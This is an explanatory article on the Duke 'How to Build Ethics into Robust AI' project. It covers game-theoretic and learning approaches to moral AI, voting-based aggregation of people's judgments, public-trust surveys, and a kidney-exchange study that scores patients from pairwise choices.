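# How to Build Ethics into Robust AI: the project of Vincent Conitzer and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong

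## The 2015 grant and the reasons for automating moral decisions

*How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence* is a research project that the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong began at Duke University in 2015. They set out to build an AI system whose moral judgments people would find plausible. The neuroscientist Jana Schaich Borg joined them, and the three were still publishing together on the subject in 2025. Their main test case is the allocation of donated kidneys, where algorithms already help decide which patients receive a transplant.

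The money came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has tried since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. In its first round of AI safety grants, the institute gave $6.5 million to 37 researchers, according to its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. Conitzer received $200,000. The institute lists him alone as primary investigator, while Duke University's *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence (2017-2018)* lists him and Sinnott-Armstrong as joint holders of the grant.

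Several other grants in the round funded work on superintelligence or self-modifying machines. Conitzer expected neither soon. In an interview from about 2016, excerpted in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Vincent Conitzer*, he said human-like AI was "on the order of decades" away. This view, which predates large language models, helps explain the project's modest scope. He wanted ordinary programs to handle trade-offs they would soon face, such as a self-driving car's choice between hitting the car ahead and veering towards a pedestrian.

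In the Future of Life Institute proposal *How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence*, the investigators wrote that most AI systems of the time based their decisions solely on consequences. People also weigh rights (to privacy, for example), family roles, past actions such as promises, and motives and intentions. A fact that bears on whether an act is right is called a *morally relevant feature*. A program that considers only consequences has no reason to keep a promise unless breaking it would make something worse later. This problem comes from what designers ask the program to maximize, and they could add a penalty for broken promises. But someone would then have to decide how large the penalty should be, and the team proposed to work on that problem.

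Conitzer and Sinnott-Armstrong wanted to build a system that could make plausible moral judgments in realistic situations. They also wanted people to be able to compare their own judgments with the system's output and notice where bias, partiality or inattention had caused errors. These goals conflict slightly, because a system that copied human judgment perfectly would also copy its mistakes, and people could learn nothing from the comparison. The team eventually chose to aim for idealized judgment, meaning the judgment a person would make if informed, clear-headed and impartial.

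### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen distinguished three main ways of getting morality into a computer in *Moral Machines*, namely top-down, bottom-up and a hybrid of the two. The team adopted these terms. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) proposed working both top-down, by extending game theory, and bottom-up, by training on human judgments, in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg gave the fullest account of the options in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021).

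In the *top-down approach*, programmers give a machine a moral theory or a set of rules to apply to cases. A familiar example is Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, under which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. If one person attacks another and the robot can protect the victim only by injuring the attacker, the law forbids both intervening and doing nothing. A machine programmed to minimize long-term suffering might calculate that it should kill everyone now, and it would also have to predict how each option would affect everyone. The philosopher W. D. Ross listed seven basic duties that can override one another, which is closer to how people think, but a computer would still need a way to determine which duty takes priority. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the biggest problem is that somebody must choose the principles. Moral theorists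 disagree about which ones to use, and it is hard to see how to justify one set over the others.

In the *bottom-up approach*, the machine is given no theory and learns from human judgments of cases. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg imagine asking perhaps 1,000 people to describe 100 moral problems each, in their own words, and to mark which option is wrong. Each person then judges 100 problems that others wrote. A program trains on 90% of the scenarios and tries to predict the verdicts on the remaining 10%. (They call this "unsupervised" learning because nobody tells the program which categories matter, but in ordinary machine-learning usage it is supervised, since the program trains on people's verdicts.) The approach needs a lot of data because any word might be a clue, even the choice between "a" and "the". A more serious objection is that the program may correctly predict that people will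 condemn an act without revealing anything they would recognize as a reason, and a patient who loses out on a kidney deserves one.

The team's own method is a *hybrid approach* in which people name the morally relevant features and a machine learns from their choices how much each one counts. Skorburg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer (2020), in *AI Methods in Bioethics*, give an example with two patients who need the same kidney. Patient A is 34, has two dependents and a history of three alcoholic drinks a day. Patient B is 46, has one dependent and no history of drinking. From many such choices, a model can estimate how much age, dependents and alcohol each affect the decision. Because people named the features, those features can often also serve as reasons for the decision.

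The objection to top-down methods still partly applies to the hybrid, because researchers have to edit the list of features, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that bias can enter when they do. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) used twenty interviews to examine whether simple models capture how people actually reason. In the 2016 interview, Conitzer worried that a machine that learns from today's moral judgments could keep us stuck with them. He said the same surveys would have produced more racist and sexist answers a century ago, and that people a century from now may see our treatment of animals as similarly wrong.

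### How a kidney exchange works

Most people have two kidneys and can live with one, so a healthy person can donate to a relative. But often the relative's body would reject the organ. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a wife who needs a kidney and a husband who is willing to give her one but has an incompatible blood type. In another family, a brother needs a kidney, and his sister is willing to donate but is also incompatible. If the sister's kidney suits the wife and the husband's suits the brother, the two pairs can swap donors and both patients get a transplant. A *kidney exchange* arranges such swaps.

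The answer is obvious with two pairs, but with many pairs, working out who can swap with whom becomes a large puzzle. Choosing one set of swaps rules out others, so matching one patient can prevent a match for another. Roughly 100,000 people in the United States were waiting for a kidney when Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg wrote.

### Conitzer's seven reasons

Even a good method for building moral judgment into a machine would leave open why anyone should use it. Conitzer (2024) addresses that question in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, a short paper that grew out of a talk in August 2023. Logic, probability and strategic reasoning each have a precise mathematical framework, which is why software can prove theorems and beat the best human poker players. He acknowledges that moral reasoning has no broadly accepted framework, and he thinks one is unlikely to appear soon.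 He gives seven reasons why AI systems may end up making moral decisions anyway, and a risk for each, but he does not argue that the benefits outweigh the downsides in any particular application. The size of the risk depends mostly on whether a person can usefully check the decision.

*Speed* is the most obvious reason to automate moral decisions, and one of the most dangerous. When an accident happens just in front of a self-driving car, the car must either brake hard, at some risk to its occupants, or swerve and perhaps hit the car alongside. Handing control to a passenger who has not been watching the road will do little good. Because nobody can review the decision in time, Conitzer sees no inherent limit on how bad the consequences could be.

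A related reason is that *people judge poorly in some conditions*, such as when they are drunk, exhausted, ill or personally involved. He imagines a program that holds back emails written after a late night of drinking. One email warns a friend about the man she has just been talking to, and the program must weigh the sender's likely regret against the chance that the warning is right. Again, there may be no time for review, although here a second person could take a quick look.

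AI systems may also have *better world models* than people do. A system that designs drugs might predict their effects better than any chemist, yet be unable to explain its reasons. Conitzer considers this case significantly riskier because people cannot effectively review a decision they do not understand.

In his view, automating for reasons of *scale* or *cost* carries milder risks. No company could have a person decide, for each of millions of users, whether to show a sensitive advertisement. A government health hotline might use AI purely to save money, and the system would have to choose which callers reach one of the few human staff. In both cases people can review a sample of decisions from time to time, and more often where more is at stake. These reviews should catch patterns of errors, but too late to help callers the system has already turned away.

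*Transparency of process* is a more complicated reason to automate. A person who matches donors to patients may be biased or take a bribe. Nobody can bribe an algorithm, and auditors can test it on as many inputs as they like. But much of that benefit disappears if officials can overrule the algorithm whenever they like, and if they promise never to overrule it, its errors stand. Conitzer suggests a compromise in which only a supermajority of human judges could overturn a decision.

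The remaining reason, *complex optimization*, matters most for this project, and his example is kidney exchange. Even finding the plan with the most transplants is computationally hard. The number of transplants also may not be the right thing to maximize, since one might care about patients' ages, general health, dependents, and perhaps even criminal records.

Conitzer objects to the natural suggestion that the algorithm propose some feasible plans and a committee of people pick one, because the committee can choose only from the plans it sees. Suppose the algorithm puts forward the ten plans with the most transplants. The committee may never see a plan that gives up one transplant to reach several very young patients, even if every member would have preferred it, because the rule for drawing up the shortlist has already settled how to trade numbers against age. The algorithm could instead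 list every reasonable plan, but the number of plans grows exponentially. A pool with just thirty independent points at which either of two swaps could go ahead would have 2³⁰ complete plans, more than a billion, and people wanted the algorithm to do that searching for them.

This argument seems right about a committee that comes in at the end, but it has less force if the committee comes in at the beginning. People can decide in advance how much age or dependents should count, and the algorithm can then look for the best plan by that standard. The team took roughly this approach with its own kidney algorithm, and Conitzer cites that work while noting that questions remain about how best to get this information from people. People still do the moral reasoning this way, but in general terms and before they know which patients it will affect.

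He thinks review can limit the risk, since people can compare each of the algorithm's plans with a human-made plan and check that it is better. This check can show that the algorithm's plan beats the human one, but not that it is the best plan available.

### Whether people accept a computer's moral decisions

The grant also paid for surveys on when the public would want a computer to decide at all. While these were under way, the Future of Life Institute reported that preferences seemed to depend on perceived capability rather than moral concerns such as fairness or harm. Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues published the work in 2018 as *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* They recruited three groups of about 100 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave them 18 scenarios ranging from criminal sentencing to a vehicle's following distance.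 Respondents marked on a seven-point scale whether humans or computers should decide.

Respondents' views of how good computers and humans are at complicated tasks consistently predicted their answers, as did how much they had heard about or experienced computers making that kind of decision. Age, empathy and appetite for risk did not. Telling respondents that a human could override the computer made no significant difference, which is striking because Conitzer's assessment of the risks relies heavily on human review.

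I would not lean hard on the contrast between capability and fairness, however tempting it is.

Respondents answered two questions, one of which was who would make the *best* decisions. That is close to a question about capability, so the wording may explain part of the link. The moral questionnaires measured how much respondents care about moral concerns in general, so they could not show whether people would object to a computer that treated someone unfairly in a particular case.

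Kramer and colleagues then tried to change people's minds. Two further groups, totalling 177 people, read a short article about kidney exchange and answered again. On average they moved about half a point towards computers on a five-point scale. Even an article that only mentioned that computers could do the job had this effect. In a last experiment with 154 people, those who imagined hearing that computers already ran kidney exchanges moved 0.78 points towards computers. When the same news came with a remark that nobody yet had enough data to compare success rates, respondents moved 0.29 points towards humans. These are small online samples, and people who are asked the same question again right after reading an article may guess what the researchers hope to see.

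Later work on moral advice, rather than decisions, found more resistance. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 participants. In the first, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, with identical advice attributed to either a human or an AI adviser. Participants trusted the AI less, were less willing to rely on it in future and put more blame on anyone who followed its advice. Even those who agreed with the AI's advice expected to disagree with it in future more often than with a human. A system that gives plausible answers, the first goal of the 2015 grant, could therefore still fail to gain people's trust.

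Distrust may matter less in practice than these ratings suggest. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave 189 people advice on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to break a promise to sell a laptop to an uncle when a stranger offers more. Participants rated the human adviser as more trustworthy, but advice labelled as AI swayed them just as much. In a second study, with 490 people, some first dealt with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be useless. For example, it told one person with idle teammates to try daily interpretive dance. When this chatbot later gave sensible-looking moral advice, it was about as persuasive as one that had been helpful from the start.

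That finding bears on the grant's second goal, because comparing their own judgment with a machine's is supposed to make people think again. People who go along with whatever seems good enough are not reconsidering their judgment. Participants were not entirely passive, though, because patently absurd reasons appeared to make the advice less persuasive in a third study.

### Later funding and the book

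The next grant was for the second goal. In 2018 the Templeton World Charity Foundation gave Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer $205,147 for a project on using AI to improve human moral judgment, according to Duke University's *Moral Artificial Intelligence (2018-2019)*.

According to eWeek, OpenAI gave Sinnott-Armstrong and Schaich Borg a larger grant, of $1 million, for algorithms that predict human moral judgments in medicine, law and business, where morally relevant features conflict. According to heise online's *Predicting moral decisions*, the funding covered three years and ended in 2025. But Duke University's *Making Moral AI* gives the dates as 1 July 2022 to 30 June 2026, and it is the more reliable source because it is the university's own grant record.

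In 2024 the three researchers published *Moral AI: And How We Get There*, a book for general readers that goes well beyond kidneys to cover privacy, racial equity, fake news and autonomous weapons. According to the summary on Penguin's *Moral AI* page, they argue that people can build and use AI safely and ethically, but only if they reflect carefully on the values they want it to have. Ball (2024) reviewed it alongside three other books on AI and robots in *A Faustian fable*, for the *Times Literary Supplement*. Ethics Unwrapped, a programme at the University of Texas, recommended it as accessible and thorough. By then Conitzer had left Duke for Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Oxford, while Sinnott-Armstrong and Schaich Borg had stayed.

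## Theoretical proposals using game theory, machine learning and voting

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which parties with different interests affect one another's outcomes. Because it is general, a better method for solving games can improve many different programs. Conitzer and colleagues wrote their 2017 frameworks paper because moral decisions had no such general theory, and they wanted to avoid separate ad hoc rules for each application, such as self-driving cars or kidney exchanges. The paper proposes two routes to a general theory, extending game theory and training machine learning systems on human judgments, and supports both with arguments and examples but no experiments.

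### The trust game and betrayal

The main example is the trust game, which economists introduced in 1995. Player 1 starts with $100 and may give any part of it back to the experimenter, who triples that amount and gives it to player 2. Player 2 may then return as much as he likes to player 1. If player 1 gives up $50, player 2 receives $150. If player 2 then returns $75, player 1 ends with $125 and player 2 with $75, so both gain.

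The standard way to solve such a game is *backward induction*, which means working out the last move first. Suppose each player cares only about their own money. Player 2 moves last and loses a dollar for every dollar he returns, so he returns nothing. Player 1 can foresee this, so she gives nothing. She ends with $100 and he with nothing. In experiments, though, people in both roles generally give money.

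Game theory can make player 2 care about player 1 by including player 1's welfare in player 2's payoff, but this doesn't capture betrayal, because payoffs attach to final outcomes and betrayal depends on how the players reached them. Suppose the experimenter gives player 1 $50 and player 2 $150, then invites player 2 to share. Player 2 has the same final amounts to choose from as he does after player 1 has given up $50, so a purely altruistic player 2 would give player 1 the same sum in both cases. Yet most people would probably judge him more harshly for keeping everything if player 1 had taken a risk to get him the money.

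Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a program cannot determine how much the players care about each other before solving the game. What player 2 owes player 1 depends on what player 1 could have had without trusting player 2, and the program must solve the game to find that out.

### An ethical solution concept

A *solution concept* is a rule that specifies which actions players will or should take. Letchford, Conitzer and Jain (2008) had already proposed one that takes betrayal into account, in *An "ethical" game-theoretic solution concept for two-player perfect-information games*. As the 2017 paper summarizes it, the procedure is to solve the game, change the players' preferences based on the solution, and solve it again, repeating as needed. After the change, player 2 wants player 1 to get at least what she could have had in the previous solution, unless this would leave him with less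 than he would have had in that solution.

A project poster by Conitzer and colleagues has a simpler case, the parking game. Player 1 is waiting for a parking spot and player 2 wants to get past her. If she stays put, she gets 3 points and he gets 0. If she moves aside, he can either drive past, which gives her 4 and him 1, or steal the spot, which gives her 0 and him 3. A selfish player 2 would steal the spot, so she stays put. The payoffs from this first solution become the standard for the second, in which player 2 wants her to get at least 3, provided that he gets at least 0. Driving past meets both conditions, so he would do that. She therefore moves aside, and both get more than in the first solution.

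The trust game shows why the procedure may need several rounds. The 2017 paper draws a version in which player 1 can give up only multiples of $50 and player 2 can return only multiples of $100. Applying the summarized rule to it by hand gives these results:

| Round | Least that player 2 wants player 1 to end with | Player 1 gives up | Player 2 returns | Final amounts (player 1, player 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
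| 1 | no minimum | $0 | $0 | $100, $0 |
| 2 | $100 | $50 | $100 | $150, $50 |
| 3 | $150 | $100 | $200 | $200, $100 |

In round 2, player 1 does not give up everything, because player 2 would return only $100, leaving her no better off than when she started. By round 3 he would return $200, and further rounds do not change the outcome.

The rule protects player 1 from losing out by trusting player 2, but it does not determine what share would be fair. In the original game, the first change makes player 2 want to return at least the $50 that player 1 gave up, and the rule does not single out the $75 of the example. The rule also covers only games with two players, while a kidney exchange has many more parties. It assumes perfect information, meaning that both players can see everything that has happened, as in chess but not in poker.

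According to the Future of Life Institute, the team then outlined an axiomatic proof for an ethical solution concept, wrote an algorithm to compute it, and planned online trust games with human players. Mathematics can show that preferences over final outcomes fail to account for betrayal and that a different rule does, but experiments are needed to test whether people who return the money do so for the reason in the rule.

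### What a game tree leaves out

Game theorists often draw a game as a tree, with a branch for each action and the payoffs at the tips. In the team's *runaway train* case, a train is about to kill one innocent person, player 2. Player 1 can leave it alone or switch it to another track, where it will kill a different innocent person, player 3. Player 2 loses 100 points on one branch, and player 3 loses 100 on the other, so the tree is symmetrical. The labels "do nothing" and "move train" on the branches help the reader but are not formally part of the game. Many philosophers and many other people would still say that switching the train is wrong, because it does harm, whereas leaving the train alone only allows harm.

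The team proposes to fix this by labeling one action at every decision point as the passive one, so that a solution concept could treat the harm that follows from it differently. A person would have to assign these labels, and would therefore make part of the moral judgment before any calculation began. Labeling is easy in the train case but much harder when a doctor switches off a ventilator, which some people regard as killing and others as letting die.

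Other omissions would need further labels. A doctor may owe more to her own patient than to someone else's, and what a person deserves may depend on something outside the game, such as an earlier crime. Wording is a different kind of problem, since people answer the same dilemma differently when it is phrased differently. A program meant to predict people's answers should reproduce this inconsistency, while one meant to make coherent judgments should avoid it. The 2017 paper allows for either aim.

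### Learning from labelled cases

The machine-learning approach starts with morally relevant features. For a car about to crash, these include the expected number of deaths from each manoeuvre and who was at fault. For allocating a kidney, they include how urgently a patient needs it and how likely their body is to reject it. Even in these narrow areas, it is hard to know when the list is complete. For example, it is unclear whether a patient's large donations to medical research should matter. For a general system, the team wanted abstract features that apply across subjects, and suggested looking for them in philosophy and moral psychology. One well-known list from moral psychology consists of harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

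Researchers would then describe many dilemmas as lists of feature values, ask people which actions are right, and use the answers to train a *classifier*, a program that learns from labelled examples how to categorize new ones. The classifier could also estimate how wrong an action is, or how likely it is to be wrong. The output of an ethical solution concept could serve as another feature, and the classifier's results might show what the game theory was missing.

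In an early test, the team used recommender systems to predict moral ratings that some of its members had already collected. These programs can guess which films a customer will like from the ratings of similar customers. In one scenario, a woman throws a stapler at a colleague who is snoring during her talk, and people rated how wrong this was from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). The Future of Life Institute reported that the best system predicted the rating correctly 55% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

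Random guessing is a weak standard, however, because a program that always names the most common rating will also beat 20% if people favour some ratings over others. On the other hand, the score counts a near miss, such as a 4 where the person chose 5, as wrong. The test is some evidence that people's moral ratings follow patterns a machine can detect. It reveals little about their reasons, and the team was still trying to interpret the features that the algorithm had generated.

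In 2017 the team thought the technology was not good enough for such programs to take in dilemmas in ordinary language. Language models now let anyone type in a dilemma and get back a verdict with reasons, though how good and how stable those verdicts are is a separate question. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people could also give their views in their own words and a language model could turn them into rankings. Programs therefore no longer need hand-picked features to take in a case, but the argument for keeping those features is that people can recognize them as reasons.

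### Letting models of people vote

People who judge the same cases often disagree. A system could follow one person or group, or use only the values that everyone shares. The 2017 paper also suggested modeling each person's values and having the models vote on the available actions. In *Social Choice for Moral AI*, Conitzer traces later work on this approach. Other researchers named it "virtual democracy" because the models stand in for voters whom nobody could consult on every decision.

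*Social choice theory* studies how to combine many people's judgments into one decision, and the result can depend heavily on the voting rule. In an example from the 2024 paper, 23 voters rank three options. Four voters rank them A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. The *Borda count* gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, and C wins. Instant runoff drops the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, and A wins. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the method breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, A over B, and B wins.

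Minorities can also lose influence when people's values are averaged. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) examined a method that other researchers had proposed for self-driving cars. It represents each person's values as a list of weights on features, averages the lists, and picks whichever option scores higher on the average. Feffer and colleagues imagine a population of two groups, each with uniform values, and calculate how often the minority wins when the groups disagree. Even if everyone answers honestly, the minority's share of wins is smaller than its share of the population. By their formula, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of disputes if the groups agree on half of all cases. If they agree on only one case in six, it wins about one dispute in eight.

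Dishonest answers make this worse. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can exaggerate in the opposite direction until the average equals the majority's true values. If the reports ever stop changing, the majority wins every dispute.

The usual defence against exaggeration is to take the median. In an example from the 2024 paper, an evaluator thinks a chatbot's answer deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6 each. By reporting 0 she can lower the average from 5 to 4, but the median stays at 6. However, Feffer and colleagues point out that taking the median weight for each feature lets the majority win every dispute, even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and following their values would be proportional and give no one a reason to lie, but the outcome would depend heavily on chance.

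Their analysis concerns averaged weights, whereas the 2017 proposal has models vote on actions. This minority would fare no better in a two-way vote, since 70 like-minded models outvote 30 every time. Over a series of decisions, though, the minority could win some. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested proportional rules over 100 rounds of choices, using data from a large online survey about self-driving cars. A kidney exchange also makes repeated decisions, so its designers could do something similar. But then a patient's chances would depend partly on which side's turn it was to win, which would be hard to explain to the patient.

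Pooling everyone's answers into one model still amounts to choosing a voting rule. Developers of language models commonly collect many people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a single score to them with a Bradley-Terry model, which the team also used in its work on kidneys. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, this ranks answers exactly as a Borda count would. If the score has to be a weighted sum of features, the model can favour one answer even when everyone prefers the other. The hybrid approach also weighs named features, so it could fail in the same way if researchers fitted one such model to many people.

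One comparison per person also reveals little about how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues note that a population indifferent between two options can produce the same totals as one split evenly into two groups with strong opposing preferences.

The 2024 paper's main recommendation is to make explicit how people's judgments are combined. Several people would rank the same answers, and a stated rule would merge their rankings before training. Alternatively, models of a representative sample of people could vote on candidate answers while the system runs. Groups that disagree deeply might build separate systems, but this would work poorly for a kidney exchange, because splitting the pool of donors and patients leaves fewer possible swaps.

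These results about voting did not require a survey, because a proof can show that a method of combining judgments sometimes fails and under which assumptions. How often the method would fail when real people choose between patients depends on how much those people disagree, which can be determined only from data.

### Whether a machine can surpass its teachers

A machine that learns morality from people might seem unable to do better than they do. In *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022) make this objection to a different system, which learns from the verdicts of hospital ethics committees. They contrast it with programs that detect lung cancer on scans, which can beat radiologists because their training includes early scans that radiologists misread, with the readings corrected by later evidence. Ethics has no such later evidence,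 so a program that learns only from committees can at best match them.

One of the 2017 paper's two replies is that combining many people's views can cancel out individual mistakes, making the result better than any one person's judgment. If five people are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority is right about 94% of the time. But voting doesn't remove a prejudice that most of them share, and Conitzer had this worry about surveys from a century ago. He has also worked on a mathematical model in which each person holds a noisy copy of one correct rule. This model describes random error well but excludes the case in which everyone is wrong in the same direction.

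The other reply is that a program may find unnoticed general principles in people's judgments, which people could use to improve their intuitions. This seems possible, but someone would still have to decide whether a new principle was an insight or a description of a common bias, and the program's accuracy at predicting people's judgments would not help them decide.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggest a third possibility. People judge simple cases well but cannot hold all the details of a complicated one in mind, so a program could learn from many simple cases and apply the pattern to complicated ones. The researchers are less sure that trade-offs carry over to hard cases. Most people find short-term pain acceptable for an adult if surgery will probably save the patient's life, but it does not follow that a child should endure three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of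 an acceptable life.

### Predicting idealized judgment

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg instead propose predicting the judgments people would make under better conditions. They describe a transplant surgeon who had to choose a recipient at 3 a.m., after a car crash had killed a kidney donor. He had a few minutes, was half asleep, could not review his patients' charts, and presumably liked some of them more than others.

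Their argument starts from the premise that moral judgments should not rest on ignorance, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion or bias. Most people accept this, at least when they criticize others, so correcting for these things holds people to their own standards. This is persuasive in general terms, but people who agree that bias is bad can still disagree about whether considering a patient's past drinking is biased.

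The next premise is that the best way to settle such disputes is to predict what each side would say without the distortion. It is modeled on the argument of Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice, who said in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg cite a 1976 study as confirming his claim. The example supports the claim that information can change moral judgments, but it concerns only one kind of error and is not enough to justify the whole method.

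They then claim that researchers can measure each distortion and that a computer can correct for it. They start from the hybrid approach but also ask people which features should not count, and check the edited list with new participants. In early surveys, the vast majority of respondents ruled out race, gender, religion and wealth, and almost all accepted urgency and time on the waiting list. Respondents were more divided over criminal records and dependents. When participants choose between patients, they can flip a coin if they see no important difference. The program learns a separate model of each participant.

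The next step is to correct for bias, ignorance and confusion. To reduce bias, researchers hide features such as race, then check whether the model still treats otherwise similar black and white patients differently, since a postcode can reveal race indirectly. To measure ignorance, they give people different amounts of information and see whether their answers change. To measure confusion, they describe patients with three, six or nine features. Someone who gives a feature great weight only when there are nine may be confused, or the extra features may have given them a good reason. For example, having children might count in a patient's favour until people learn that the patient abused them. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that confusion is hard to tell apart from a good reason, and that they have not tried all of these tests.

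The last premise is that the judgment of an informed, rational and impartial observer is evidence of what is right. They do not say that this judgment makes an act right, so they avoid a long dispute in moral philosophy. The surgeon would still make the decision. If a program trained on his past choices predicted that he would decide the same way when informed, rational and impartial, he could be more confident. If it predicted a different decision, he would have reason to stop and think or to ask a colleague.

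Critics fear that doctors who rely on such a program will lose their moral skills and fail to notice its mistakes. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call these dangers overblown and think the benefits outweigh them. They compare the program to GPS, which drivers sensibly trust over their own instincts. But unlike a driver, who can tell whether she has arrived, a surgeon never finds out whether the program was right.

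Parts of the prediction can be tested. Researchers could predict how uninformed people would answer if they knew more, then inform them and compare. They could also predict how people would answer after sleeping, or after seeing a question worded in two ways, and check those predictions too. Each test covers only one correction, and nobody can observe a person who is fully informed, clear-headed and impartial all at once. Asking the surgeon whether he accepts the prediction is a weaker test, because people readily accept advice that looks sensible.

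In the 2024 paper, Conitzer and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about correcting people's answers. They ask whether the "true" values behind those answers correspond to anything real, and whether a correction might remove valuable information. They also ask whether someone could abuse such corrections to dismiss inconvenient answers, as a hospital might if it disliked the public's views on kidney allocation and called them confused.

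## A survey and simulation of kidney exchange

The team's most complete trial of the hybrid approach is *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020), which used the public's judgments to break ties in a kidney exchange algorithm. One group of people named the features, and another chose between patients. A statistical model turned those choices into scores, which the algorithm used in a simulated exchange. Sinnott-Armstrong, Conitzer and the computer scientist John Dickerson were co-authors. The team ran the surveys in 2016 and 2017 and first presented the work at a conference in 2018.

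### The exchange as a graph

Computer scientists represent an exchange's pool as a *compatibility graph*. Each point stands for a patient and the donor who came with them. An arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give a kidney to the second pair's patient. A swap is a *cycle*, a route along the arrows that ends where it began, so every patient receives a kidney and every donor gives one. Exchanges typically limit cycles to two, three or four pairs because all the operations must happen at the same time. Otherwise a donor could back out once their own patient had a kidney. Many exchanges also use chains, which begin with a donor who has no patient of their own and gives to a stranger.

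The basic aim is to choose cycles that share no pair and together produce the most transplants. Even a tiny pool can have a tie, as the paper's example shows. Pairs 1 and 3 each have a patient with blood type B and a donor with type A, while pair 2 has a type A patient and a type B donor. Pair 2 can swap with pair 1 or pair 3, but not both. Either way, two patients get a kidney and one goes without. A standard algorithm may choose either swap, depending on details of the software. Freedman and colleagues wanted to use morally relevant features to break such ties instead.

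### Which features people named

They first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk to imagine that a country was writing a new policy for allocating kidneys. Each person listed four features that the policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Two researchers independently sorted the answers into categories and dropped features that the US national exchange already used, such as medical compatibility.

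| Feature | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health behavior, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health, apart from kidney disease | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude | 6 | 0 |

The researchers kept the top three features because support dropped sharply after the third. Age probably led partly because the instructions gave it as an example of a feature the policy might consider. People answering an open-ended question also tend to name whatever comes to mind first. Only nine people mentioned criminal record, but Freedman and colleagues suggest that 30 might have accepted it if asked directly. A low count is therefore weak evidence that people reject a feature. Asking the public made the list less arbitrary, but the researchers still chose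 the wording, the categories and the cut-off.

### Choosing between eight patients

For the next survey, the researchers gave each feature two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had taken one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values make eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. For each pair, a new group of 289 people each chose which patient should get the one available kidney, making 8,092 of these *pairwise comparisons* in total. Half the respondents saw the two patients in the opposite order, in case position affected the answers.

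Respondents chose the 30-year-old who rarely drank and had no other health problem in 94.0% of the comparisons that included this patient. They chose the 70-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer in 6.4%. Heavy drinking counted against a patient more than past cancer did. Among the young patients, respondents chose the one who rarely drank but had had cancer in 76.8% of comparisons, and the one who drank heavily but had not had cancer in 63.2%. The researchers warn that this may not hold for other habits and illnesses, such as drinking soda or a cancer that is not in remission.

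The choices do not show why drinking mattered so much. Some respondents may have blamed the heavy drinker for his illness, while others may have expected him to damage the new kidney. An exchange could address the second concern with a medical assessment, but not the first, which is about what people deserve. So the reason for a decision can remain unclear even when people name the features in advance.

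The survey also gave each feature only two values, so the answers cannot show how people would treat a 50-year-old, or at what point between one drink a month and five a day they would lose sympathy for a patient. Respondents took seven minutes on average to finish the whole survey, which leaves less than 15 seconds for each choice.

### From choices to scores

The *Bradley-Terry model* treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every player has a score, and the model estimates the scores from who beat whom. If patient i has score pᵢ and patient j has score pⱼ, the probability that a respondent picks i is

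P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Only the ratios between scores matter, so researchers can set one score to 1. In the paper's illustration, 100 people judge each pairing of patients a, b and c. They pick a over b 63 times, a over c 72 times and b over c 58 times. With a's score set to 1.00, the model gives b a score of 0.57 and c a score of 0.40. It therefore predicts that people will pick a over b 1.00/(1.00 + 0.57) of the time, or about 64%. The other predictions are 71% for a over c and 59% for b over c.

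The model has only two scores to adjust and three percentages to fit, so the best overall fit leaves all three predictions slightly off. Scores of 0.587 for b and 0.389 for c would match the first two percentages exactly, but the prediction for b over c would then be 60% instead of 58%.

Freedman and colleagues scored the eight patients in two ways. The direct method gives each patient a separate score. The feature-based method estimates a weight for each feature and calculates the scores from those weights.

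| Age | Drinks before diagnosis | Other health problem | Chosen | Direct score | Feature-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | none | 94.0% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 | 0.291 |
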